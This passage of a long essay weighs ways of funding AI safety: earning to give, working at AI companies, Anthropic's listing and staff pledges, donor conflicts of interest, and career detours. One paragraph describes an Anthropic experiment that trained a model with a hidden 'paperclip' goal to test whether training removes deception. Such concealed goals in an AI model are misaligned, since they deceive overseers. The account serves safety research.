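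These calculations all assume that a failed business produces nothing, but FTX did enormous harm. Suppose a founder has a one-in-ten chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does none. On average she does 10. If her business also has a one-in-five chance of doing 60 units of harm to its customers and her cause, the average falls to −2, and she should do something else. An ordinary software company is unlikely to do that much harm. The danger is much greater at a company that holds other people's savings, or whose founder has made himself the public face of a movement.

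Bankman-Fried took risk neutrality further than almost anyone. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value on Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds the average outcome is 22% better than not playing, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had a good justification. But caring about the average outcome does not justify fraud, since an honest estimate has to include the customers' losses and the chance of getting caught. The person making that estimate also wants to go ahead, and nobody else can check it while the scheme is secret. It is therefore sensible to refuse to steal even when the calculation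 seems to favor it, because the arithmetic may be wrong or the motives bad.

### The founders who never became donors

A list of large donors makes founding a company look like a good way to fund safety, because everyone on it succeeded. This is survivorship bias. Suppose a thousand people start companies for this purpose, and five make fortunes and give generously. Only those five will appear on charities' websites, so someone who reads only the websites will see five successes and none of the other 995 attempts.

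Someone about to found a company to fund AI safety needs to know how many founders with that aim become large donors, and nobody seems to have counted. A donor list can show only how many large donors got rich by founding companies. Founders who didn't succeed have little reason to publicise what happened. Hales and Goertzel wrote about their attempts, but most people in their position have probably left no account.

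Donors such as Thiel and Tallinn are also a poor guide to what a researcher could expect to earn by starting a company. A huge number of people start companies, for all sorts of reasons, and the field can seek donations from any who get rich, while the researcher has only her own company to rely on. Hall and Woodward's figures are a better starting point because their average includes founders who received nothing, but she would need to adjust them for her chance of raising venture money.

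## Earning money at the companies that build AI

The engineer could also work at an AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which might pay him more than the bank would. But his work there might add to the danger he wants to reduce. In his 2002 argument, Yudkowsky feared that paid work would achieve nothing for the cause, but he didn't consider that it might set the cause back.

### The sign problem

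If a donor does harm while earning, his donations have to outweigh that harm before he does any good overall. The sign problem is that his total effect on safety could be positive or negative.

The formula for donations needs one more term. Let H be the harm the job does in a year, measured in the years of safety research it would take to undo it. Let s be the part of that harm that the next candidate would have done anyway. The engineer's yearly effect is then:

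qD / C − (1 − s)H

With the earlier values, donating $150,000 a year adds 0.3 of a year of research. Suppose H is 2. If the next candidate would have done 90% of the harm, the engineer adds harm equal to 0.2 of a year of research, for a net gain of 0.1. If the next candidate would have done 80% of it, he adds 0.4, for a net loss of 0.1.

Even if he does more good than harm at the AI company, he might do more good at the bank. If working at the bank doesn't affect AI risk and he can give $150,000, he adds the full 0.3 there. For the AI job to match that, it has to pay him enough to give $250,000 a year in the 90% case and $350,000 in the 80% case. Some AI companies pay that much more.

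An engineer who takes a job at an AI company to donate his salary should be careful about assuming that he is easy to replace. Companies pay some engineers very high salaries because nobody else can do the job as well, so the engineers who can donate the most are often the hardest to replace. Rejected candidates also tend to stay in the industry. If Anthropic hires him and the runner-up goes to OpenAI, Anthropic can do little more than it could have with the runner-up, but OpenAI may have gained an engineer.

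H is much harder to estimate than the other terms. One crude method is to count only the time the safety field loses. Suppose Anthropic's work in one year brings dangerous AI six months closer. About 1,100 people work on safety, so the field would lose 550 person-years of work. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, so each is responsible for about 0.1 person-years on average. The engineer's donation would outweigh that loss three times over, even without allowing for replaceability.

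This method leaves out much of what people fear. Governments would lose the same six months, and competitors trying to keep up might test their models less carefully. H could then be 2, or 20. It could also be negative if the company makes AI safer than it would otherwise have been, in which case the engineer's donation adds to the good he does at work. Nobody has measured H, and most disagreement about taking these jobs is about how large it is.

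### The case for working there

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't on a path to develop AI safely. They argue that a company can't lead on safety without building advanced models.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project that shows why researchers want capable models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him that a naive deception might disappear just because it was inefficient. Hubinger agreed and added that if the deception disappeared, the reason might be that he hadn't tried hard enough to create it. A test like this means more when the model is good at deceiving people.

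Other safety research doesn't need a leading model. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with automated researchers, the agents ran on Claude, but the models they trained were small and freely available. A nonprofit could have run much the same experiment by paying for access to Claude.

Anthropic also has far more money than any donor. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), while Coefficient Giving expects to commit a little over $1 billion to AI safety in the whole year. But Anthropic's revenue has to cover all its expenses, not just safety work. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, although it made a profit of $2.46 billion on an adjusted measure that excludes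 pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. An engineer who brings in another $1 million can't assume that much of it will reach the company's safety researchers.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as linking the company's commercial success to its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand. That seems right about everyday failures, since no bank wants a chatbot that lies to its customers. But businesses have much less reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, whichever AI company they had bought from.

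A leading company also influences the rules for AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. It denied that the donation was for its own benefit, arguing that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led a February 2026 revision of its safety policy that recommends outside reviews of major AI companies' safety claims. He has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, since companies are more likely to adopt them. People who think slowing down is the most important measure will find this argument unconvincing.

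Anthropic's founders have tried to keep the power to put safety ahead of profit. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on important company matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and the company warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next leading model from November to January to improve safety and security, according to a headline summary in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. This is a small sign that the company will put safety ahead of profit, but the stock's rise suggests that the delay didn't deter investors for long, and a year's delay would be a better test.

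### The case against

Critics think companies like Anthropic speed up the race they were meant to make safer. Anthropic's history gives them some support. Its founders left OpenAI over safety and then built OpenAI's closest competitor. In October 2026 OpenAI was hurrying to secure money from investors before Anthropic's listing, according to sources quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. It had also cut the prices of its cheaper models. OpenAI would have faced Google and other competitors without Anthropic, so Anthropic is responsible for only part of this pressure. This is the replaceability argument applied to a company, and it has the same weakness as when it is applied to an engineer.

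MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to building superintelligence. On that view, a talented engineer at any leading AI company is doing harm, and donating money does little to make up for it.

Commercial pressure can also weaken a company's commitment to safety. Jan Leike, a safety leader at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. His choice is evidence for both sides, because he had seen products take priority over safety at one AI company and still thought it worth working at another. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, which reported his move, also questioned whether Anthropic's unusual structure could withstand pressure from investors such as Amazon and Google.

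Anthropic's staff are also investors in the company. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has worried about whether it can keep people who are committed to its mission when so much money is involved. Interviewers have reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, and one candidate admitted he wouldn't be happy.

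Promising to give the money away solves only part of this problem. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares and plans to donate $4 million. If a long pause in AI development halved the share price, she would lose $500,000 and her charities would lose $2 million. She has less to lose personally than a colleague who plans to keep everything, but the loss to her charities also gives her an unselfish reason to oppose the pause.

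The strongest arguments for working at an AI company apply only to certain jobs. Hubinger's research, for example, may well have needed a model that only a few companies had. An engineer who speeds up a coding product so that he can donate his pay can't claim credit for that research, though he helps pay for it. He also contributes more directly to the race than Hubinger does, so whether he does more good than harm depends much more on his donations.

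### What Anthropic's listing made available

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it had promised but not yet issued. A private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total proceeds to more than $107 billion. The banks running the public offering then bought extra shares, which raised its proceeds from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

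Nearly all of this money went to Anthropic to spend on its business. The money charities hope for would come from shares that the founders, staff and company already held.

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. The pledge was worth about $107 billion on 24 November, when the shares fell to $79.42 (Mint, *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*), and about $170 billion on 4 December, when they were at $126 (MarketBeat, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*).

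The pledge isn't legally binding, and the founders can't sell most of their shares for a year after the listing. They did sell about $2 billion of shares in the offering, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each received more than $280 million.

About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares to charity through a company matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer ones. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for staff pledges made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimates that the staff's pledges could be worth $23 billion and the company's contribution $53 billion.

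For a long-serving employee, this multiplies D by four. If she gives shares worth $150,000, charities receive $600,000, which would outweigh a lot of harm.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may receive another 2% of the shares each time the company's valuation rises by half, but the board can decide not to add any. The first of these steps is at $124.50 a share, slightly below the price on 4 December. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* adds that the fund can't spend money on lobbying or political campaigns, and that Anthropic owns it outright, so the company has set the shares aside but hasn't given them to anyone else.

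The table separates what Anthropic and its people have already given from what they have set aside or promised. It values shares at about $95.

| Money | Status | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | given | $20 million | AI safety policy |
| City of San Francisco | given | $50 million | not AI safety |
| Research on AI and jobs | committed by the company | $200 million | not mainly AI safety |
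| Public Benefit Fund | set aside, still owned by the company | $80 billion | spreading the benefits of AI |
| Company match | reserved, and due if staff give | $53 billion | chosen by staff |
| Staff pledges | promised | $23 billion | chosen by staff |
| Founders' pledges | promised, not binding | $128 billion | chosen by founders |

Of these gifts and promises, only the $20 million for politics has definitely gone to something close to AI safety. The others could do a lot of good without lowering the risk from AI. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been arranging a larger supply of mobile phones to reach more people if donations surge. Animal charities also expect more support, and at least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

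If even 5% of the staff's pledges and the company's match went to AI safety, that would be $3.8 billion, an enormous sum by the field's standards. The engineer's own donations would then do much less good, which was Kaufman's reason for giving before this money arrived.

The money will arrive gradually. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most have to schedule their sales in advance, many by at least 60 days. A German article, *Anthropic Aktie*, lists the dates when more shares become available, starting on 15 December 2026. The largest release, of about 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares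 until then.

Some gifts may then sit for years in donor-advised funds. Donors can't take money back from these accounts, but they can wait as long as they like before recommending a charity to receive it.

The engineer probably couldn't make a similar fortune by joining now. Anthropic's first investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share in 2021, and their shares had grown more than 300-fold by the time of the listing. Another 300-fold rise would value the company at about $450 trillion, several times the world's annual output. He might still earn a very high salary, which is a better basis for his plans than the gains of people who joined in 2021.

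### Donors with a stake in the company

Suppose a nonprofit tests Anthropic's models and gets half its budget from Anthropic's staff. If it finds a serious problem, the company may have to delay a product, the share price may fall, and the donors will have less to give. The testers can see this without any threat from the donors.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an EA Forum commenter who predicted that donors from AI companies would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities whose work suited them. The article suggests that groups that test models or do alignment research will gain, while groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, probably won't. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient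 Giving is also Transformer's main funder, a conflict of interest that Transformer disclosed.

One counterexample is Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic who gave money in 2026 to MIRI, a group that wants to stop what Anthropic is doing. He and his wife had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. One donor can't show how thousands of employees will behave, especially since he never depended on Anthropic for a salary.

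A more subtle problem is that many of these donors and charities already think alike. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community's social circles and could become major donors to the groups that might review the company. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer whose donors own Anthropic shares could meet that rule and still depend on the share price for funding. Even with no money involved, reviewers who share the company's beliefs may miss the same dangers the company does.

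Safety groups have very different rules about this money:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter than this in practice and has turned donations down.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from the leading AI companies and also from their employees.
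- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees when Transformer asked in early 2026.

METR's written rule would apparently still allow it to accept $1 million from an ordinary Anthropic engineer whose wealth is all in company shares. Tarbell's rule wouldn't, and seems better suited to any group whose job is to judge AI companies. Tarbell's rule makes less sense for a group that trains new researchers, which would give up a lot of money to avoid a much smaller conflict of interest.

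Donors could avoid much of the problem by funding different things. Anthropic's staff could pay for training and research, while people with no stake in AI companies paid for testing and journalism. This would require enough donors without such a stake, and Coefficient Giving has said it wants more of them. Anthropic's staff would also need to make some of their own funding decisions, because if they all gave through Coefficient Giving, it would have even more influence over the field than it has now.

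Some people think these worries are overdone. One reader of Transformer's article agreed that money from AI companies' staff was a real problem for groups that monitor those companies, but saw no reason to object to billions of dollars going to well-tested health charities. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has strongly criticised effective altruism, expects most of Anthropic's staff to keep their promises. He would like them to spend money on improving their own industry, because they understand it better than they understand malaria. But he warned that paying people to hold you accountable is risky, and that individual companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable.

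These donors could do a great deal for AI safety and still be the wrong people to fund checks on Anthropic. A charity can allow for both by deciding, before anyone offers money, which of its projects they may fund.

### Smaller businesses that support safety work

People in AI safety also run businesses that are much smaller than Anthropic and don't train leading models. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum, rents out Lighthaven, a conference site in Berkeley. Elicit sells an AI tool for finding and summarising scientific papers. It grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to make AI reasoning easier for people to check. Goodfire sells tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, and Anthropic is one of its investors.

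Under Yudkowsky's 2002 rule, renting out Lighthaven is an acceptable by-product if Lightcone wants a place for safety researchers to meet anyway and rents it to other people on the remaining days. It fits the rule less well if the staff spend most of their time looking for outside bookings, such as weddings.

A busy venue may contribute little money. In an invented example, a venue that takes in $3 million a year and costs $2.9 million to run has $100,000 left, less than half the cost of a researcher. If one manager would otherwise have done safety work worth $250,000, the field is $150,000 worse off, unless the events are worth at least that much. Rent that only covers the venue's costs can still be valuable, because it gives safety groups somewhere to meet without a donor having to pay.

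Work at Elicit and Goodfire has a better chance of both earning money and advancing safety. An engineer who makes it easier to see why a model gave an answer may help both paying customers and safety researchers. Webmind hoped for something similar, but its products and research gradually diverged. The same could happen to a safety business whose customers mostly want faster summaries or a model that makes fewer mistakes with invoices.

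Their work also carries a small risk of doing more harm than good. A tool that speeds up safety research also speeds up work on more powerful AI, and a developer who understands a model's inner workings may use that knowledge to make it more capable. The risk is probably much lower than at a company that trains the most powerful models, but the founders don't have Anthropic's billions to offset it, so they have to rely on the product helping safety more than it speeds up the race.

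## Skills, reputation and contacts gained outside safety

A founder whose company fails has no money to donate, but she has experience of hiring people, managing them and running out of cash. If she joins a safety organisation, that experience may have made her better at her new job. So the fourth premise, that the venture will probably fail, doesn't settle whether she wasted her time.

Skills, reputation and contacts are forms of what 80,000 Hours calls career capital, meaning anything that puts a person in a better position to do good later. Its May 2026 chapter *Career capital*, by Benjamin Todd, divides career capital into skills, connections, credentials, character and runway. Some of these are much easier to bring into AI safety than others.

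### What transfers

Engineering skill transfers well to AI safety if the work is similar. A programmer who has trained AI models at a software company can do much the same work for a safety group, while one who has built payment systems will have more to learn.

Management and operations skills probably transfer better still, because running a payroll is much the same everywhere. Todd told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that many organisations name operations, including management, accounting and hiring, as one of their biggest shortages. But the type of company matters. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* argues that a start-up is better preparation for a small, improvised project than a consultancy like McKinsey, which mainly prepares people for work in large corporations.

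Someone who wants to learn management might still learn it sooner inside AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that a junior employee has about a one in 15 chance of promotion over three years at an organisation that isn't growing, and about one in three at an organisation that doubles in size. The field nearly tripled in the three years to September 2025. But the teaching may be worse. 80,000 Hours thinks small nonprofits are more often dysfunctional than small companies, because they can survive for as long as donors like their story.

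Credentials help the person who has them more than they help the field. If an employer picks a candidate over someone equally good because her CV lists a famous company, AI safety gains nothing. The field benefits only if the credential helps an employer recognise a better candidate, or lets its holder do something that others in the field can't, such as practise law.

Todd thinks contacts are a weak reason to take a corporate job, because people at a nonprofit meet others who care about the same problem, while people at a corporation meet "random accountants". That seems right for someone looking for collaborators. But people in a small field soon know one another, so an official or investor from outside might be a more useful contact than another safety researcher. *The career and the community*, a 2019 blog post, argues against 80,000 Hours' focus on specific skills, because people often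 become influential mainly through their broader career capital. A senior civil servant, for example, may have more influence through the meetings she attends than through any exceptional skill.

### When a detour pays

Suppose a person has N useful years left and spends k of them outside AI safety. If she would have done one unit of safety work a year, she gives up k units, and has N − k years to make up for them. The detour pays only if it raises her later output by more than:

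k / (N − k)

| Years spent outside | 20 useful years left | 10 useful years left | 5 useful years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 2 | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 67% | 400% |

Two years of work outside safety are easy to justify for someone who has 20 years left to affect how AI turns out, but very hard to justify if she has only five. Even a 25-year-old has only about five such years if she expects dangerous AI in 2031.

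80,000 Hours gives the example of someone with five years left who spends one of them becoming 30% more productive, and so does 5.2 years' worth of work at the old pace instead of 5. To show that gains this large are possible, it notes that college graduates earn around 50% more than people who stop at high school. But a degree takes about four years, so a 50% gain would increase total output only for someone with more than 12 useful years left. The comparison works better for a student with one year of college left. The economist Bryan Caplan found that the final year raises earnings by roughly 30%, although he thinks much of the benefit comes from having the degree and not from learning.

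The gain also has to be on top of what she would have learned in a safety job. American workers' earnings grow by about 3.3% a year between the ages of 25 and 34, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites. If pay is a fair guide to output, two ordinary years make someone about 7% more productive. She would probably improve at least that much in a safety job, so she would have to learn a good deal faster than that in the outside job.

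The formula is too strict, though, if she wouldn't achieve much in her first years. If she would do only half a unit a year in her first two years, the two-year thresholds fall to about 6% and 33%. They also fall if later years matter more. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties. If the last of her five years counts as much as the other four combined, a two-year detour needs to raise her output by only 33%.

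Most people don't know their own N. Suppose someone thinks five years and 20 years are equally likely. A two-year detour then has to raise her output by 19%, which is much closer to the 11% required if she has 20 years than to the 67% required if she has five. This is because she would use her new skills for 18 years in the longer case and only three in the shorter one. If a year's work does three times as much good when AI comes early, because fewer people will have prepared, the threshold rises to 30%.

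### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours has changed its mind about career detours more than once. Its early page *Self-developer* advised people to start in careers that would give them generally valuable skills, connections and credentials. The page argued that nobody could predict which opportunities would matter later, and reported that 80,000 Hours had found many people who raised their income by 20–100% within six months by learning to program.

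By the end of 2017 it thought this advice had misled people. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* says that some of its most engaged readers were choosing consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups, which it considered rarely the best first step for someone focused on its top problems. It gave three reasons:

- Knowledge and contacts specific to a problem are usually more useful than general ones to someone who has already chosen that problem.
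- People can often build career capital in a job that does good immediately.
- In some fields, having committed people now had become worth much more than having them later.

80,000 Hours planned to publish a correction in January 2018, but a year later the old article was still on its site with only a warning added at the top. Someone who followed the guide in 2018 could have joined a consultancy on advice that 80,000 Hours no longer believed.

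Later, when it introduced a series on building skills, 80,000 Hours raised the opposite worry, that some people were neglecting career capital in order to have an impact right away. It said career capital matters even for urgent problems, and that whether to do a PhD in machine learning doesn't depend much on when someone expects advanced AI. This is hard to reconcile with the formula if a PhD delays safety work. American doctorates take a median of 5.7 years, so for someone with 20 useful years left, a PhD would have to raise later output by 40% to make up for the lost time, and someone with five years left wouldn't finish in time. The advice makes more sense if the student does safety research during the PhD, because then she gives up much less.

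Todd's 2026 advice falls between these positions. He warns against going straight into a job that teaches too little, and also against collecting general credentials for years. On the podcast he described three possible futures: AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, they do so by the early 2030s, or progress stalls for decades. He thinks most young people should plan for the middle case. Some people argue for planning only for the earliest date, because the world will be least prepared then. Todd replied that a student who hasn't graduated by then could do very little, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much. He thinks established people can concentrate on the earliest case because they have less to gain from further preparation.

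Those multipliers are guesses, but if they are right, even a very long detour would be worthwhile. Someone who became ten times as useful after ten years in government would need only about 13 months afterwards to make up for that time. But most people who go into government never become that influential. If one in ten does, and the other nine end up no more useful than they would have been anyway, the average person would need 11 years afterwards to make up for the ten spent in government.

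For people who want to work on AI safety now, Todd recommends a crash course, conversations with people in the field, and applications to as many jobs and fellowships as possible. He says people have made the change within months. If nobody makes an offer, he suggests spending a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or anywhere else that teaches it well. Applying first seems right, because people can't know whether a safety group will hire them until they apply. If none will, they give up little by working elsewhere, so even a small improvement in their skills makes that time worthwhile.

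### People who moved into safety

Daniel Ziegler could already code when he left university and wanted to do technical safety research. According to 80,000 Hours, he skipped an ordinary software job and emailed Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, to ask how to get into the field. He spent six weeks studying with a housemate, and they read 20 to 30 important papers and practised coding the main algorithms. He then got a job as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours thinks this saved him at least several years.

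Bilal Chughtai left a PhD in cosmology after a week and took an outside job that would improve his programming, while studying machine learning on the side. After several fellowships he joined Google DeepMind to study the inner workings of AI models. The outside job taught him programming skills he needed, but he learned machine learning in his own time, and he might have learned it sooner by studying full-time, as Ziegler did, if he could have afforded to.

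Jess Whittlestone took the longest route of the three. She studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, and then moved into AI ethics and policy. She later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. A safety nonprofit would have struggled to teach her how policy work is done, so her time outside safety was probably much less of a detour than it looks.

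80,000 Hours also describes a woman called Kate who made the opposite choice. She joined a nonprofit straight from university, soon found she couldn't advance, and went back to the corporate sector for several years. She thinks she would have done better to start there. According to 80,000 Hours, nonprofit leaders often recommend training elsewhere first.

These are 80,000 Hours' summaries, and it chose people whose stories illustrate its advice. Todd, by contrast, describes his own career. He says that early on he would probably have concluded that investing offered better career capital than starting a nonprofit. He now believes he learned more, achieved more and met more interesting people by co-founding 80,000 Hours. He may well be right, but he never found out what investing would have taught him. He also told the podcast that he almost wishes he had moved into AI around 2015 or 2016,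 when his organisation first encouraged it, because people who did so are now often senior figures in the field.

In these cases people picked up programming or knowledge of government outside the field, but learned about AI by studying it or working on it. A two-year software job is therefore a poor way to prepare for AI research if a few months of study would be enough to get hired, though it may be a good one for someone who can't yet program.

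Gaining career capital can also do harm. *Our mistakes* describes a biologist who published research to advance their career after an 80,000 Hours adviser was too relaxed about the risks. The biologist later regretted it, fearing that the work might help someone develop a dangerous technology. An engineer who joins a leading AI company to gain skills faces a similar problem, even if they plan to leave after two years.

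### An audience from fiction

From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic by experiment. It isn't about AI, and he arguably shouldn't have written it under his 2002 rule against anything that didn't directly advance the goal. But people in AI safety often credit the story with leading readers to LessWrong, and from there to the field.

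It is hard to tell how many of the researchers who credit the story would have entered the field anyway, because they could honestly call it important to them in either case. Suppose the story took two years of Yudkowsky's working time and ten safety researchers now say it brought them in. If two of them would never have come without it, and each does five years of work at half his productivity, the field gains the equivalent of five years of his work for the two he spent. If all ten would have come three months later by another route, it gains only 1.25 years.

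According to its EA Forum post, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in late 2020, most of them involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future. It asked in several ways what had been important in their path to that work, but it had mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew. A survey like this can show that a book mattered to people who became involved, but it leaves out readers who enjoyed the book and did nothing, and any who decided that people worried about AI were odd.

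Even organisations that try to measure their influence can overestimate it. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, questioned some of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had counted among its biggest successes. When she asked in detail what they would otherwise have done, some gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that 80,000 Hours had claimed twice the effect it really had on the career changes it tracked. It has staff who work on this question, so a novelist who only hears from a few grateful readers could be wrong by much more.

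An audience may also lose interest when an author changes the subject. 80,000 Hours encourages people to pursue almost anything they might excel at, even a hobby, but adds that the less relevant the field, the bigger the success has to be. For example, it says that people who build a social media following around a narrow topic often find that the site's algorithm shows their posts to fewer people when they write about anything else. Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model, horrified her agent by making videos in favour of nuclear power, but gradually built a new following for them. Romil Depala, a magician, helped create online channels with billions of views. In 2026 he used what he had learned to bring several AI risk nonprofits tens of thousands of extra views, which is useful but a tiny fraction of the attention he can get for other things.

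Yudkowsky's story probably kept more of its audience because it was about how to think clearly, which was also LessWrong's main subject. The novelist's books might keep readers in a similar way if they deal with AI or with the habits of mind that make people take the risk seriously. Otherwise, she would probably need to be very famous for many readers to follow her to AI safety.

### Buying a hearing

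Tallinn, whose donations helped keep MIRI going, also invested in AI companies so that the people running them would listen to him. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round. An investor can usually meet the founders, and sometimes gets a seat on the board. Tallinn had reason to think this access would be useful. In 2011 he told Karnofsky that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the dangers.

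Founders listen most to an investor they can't easily replace. Tallinn's investment gives him influence if nobody else would have supplied the money, but in that case it has also made the company possible. If ten other people would have supplied it, his investment hardly speeds up the company, but the founders can ignore him. An investor who wants influence without adding to the danger needs to offer something other than money, such as advice the founders value.

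This kind of influence can also disappear. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's early investors lost the say their shares had given them. At Anthropic, the founders control a majority of votes on important matters, so other shareholders have to persuade them. If an investor objects too often, the founders may stop asking for his opinion or leave him out of the next funding round, so he might keep quiet to protect his influence and never use it.

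People can also get a hearing without money. In the same conversation, recorded by Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn said that Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead developer of general AI, had told other developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Yudkowsky had earned that recommendation by writing about AI.

Tallinn also used his own reputation to support the institute. When Karnofsky complained that its staff had few technical credentials, Tallinn answered that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch for their intelligence. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that the institute's ideas would apply to real AI systems. Karnofsky still disagreed with Tallinn after a month of emails, but five years later Karnofsky's organisation made its first grant to MIRI. The conversation may have contributed to that decision, but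 so may five years of progress in AI, and even Karnofsky might not know how much each mattered.

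## Day jobs, side projects and rest

The first premise of the argument is that outside work takes hours away from safety work. Yudkowsky supported this premise in 2002 with his own experience. In July 2010 another programmer told him that he could have kept an ordinary job all along and achieved just as much.

### The 2010 dispute about day jobs

*Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden* (2010), a LessWrong post by a writer called Roko, was about the social costs of altruism. In the comments, a programmer who used the name cousin_it turned the discussion to the Singularity Institute. He couldn't see why anyone needed it. He wrote that if a university job didn't suit Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky could have worked a day job and published his ideas online, as many scientists had done.

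Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't have written and held a job at the same time. Some people had done both, but they were exceptions, and nobody knew how much faster they would have worked full-time. Cousin_it answered that a day job didn't have to be exhausting. He went to the office once a week and had more free time than he knew what to do with. He asked what Yudkowsky's working hours had that such free time lacked. "Time, mental energy, focus," Yudkowsky replied. He felt insulted and suggested trying the same thing with nuclear engineers and lawyers.

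Vladimir Nesov, who did related research without pay from the institute, pointed out that finding a job like cousin_it's takes luck or ingenuity. He argued that earning a living is a distraction that money can remove, so someone should remove it. This is a good argument for paying researchers whom donors already trust, but it doesn't help those whom nobody will fund.

Cousin_it's best-known example was Albert Einstein, who developed special relativity while working as a patent clerk. Cousin_it imagined Einstein instead setting up a Relativity Foundation that spent ten years promoting a forthcoming theory without publishing any rigorous results. The example works better as a complaint about the institute's output than as advice about jobs, because Einstein left the patent office for a university post in 1909 and was too unusual to be a good model for planning a career.

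Cousin_it also suggested working in a university. Another commenter agreed that academics have higher status and better access to grants, but said they also have heavy teaching loads and spend years on research chosen to win a permanent post. The economist Robin Hanson had spent many years on fairly standard topics before he got one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of cousin_it's examples of an academic, worked at an Oxford institute he had founded. He funded it mostly with donations, which let it study what he thought important but meant that he relied on donors much as Yudkowsky did.

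His other example was Wei Dai, who had made progress on some of Yudkowsky's problems without working for the institute. But Wei Dai didn't think his own case proved the point, because he worked on philosophical questions that interested him and happened to be relevant. He said that if he wanted to build a safe AI, he would want a secure source of funding, a full-time team and a building. Cousin_it replied that nobody knew enough to start building one, and that a lack of money wasn't holding back mathematical breakthroughs. Wei Dai answered that researchers have several interests, and may drift towards the ones that bring money and status.

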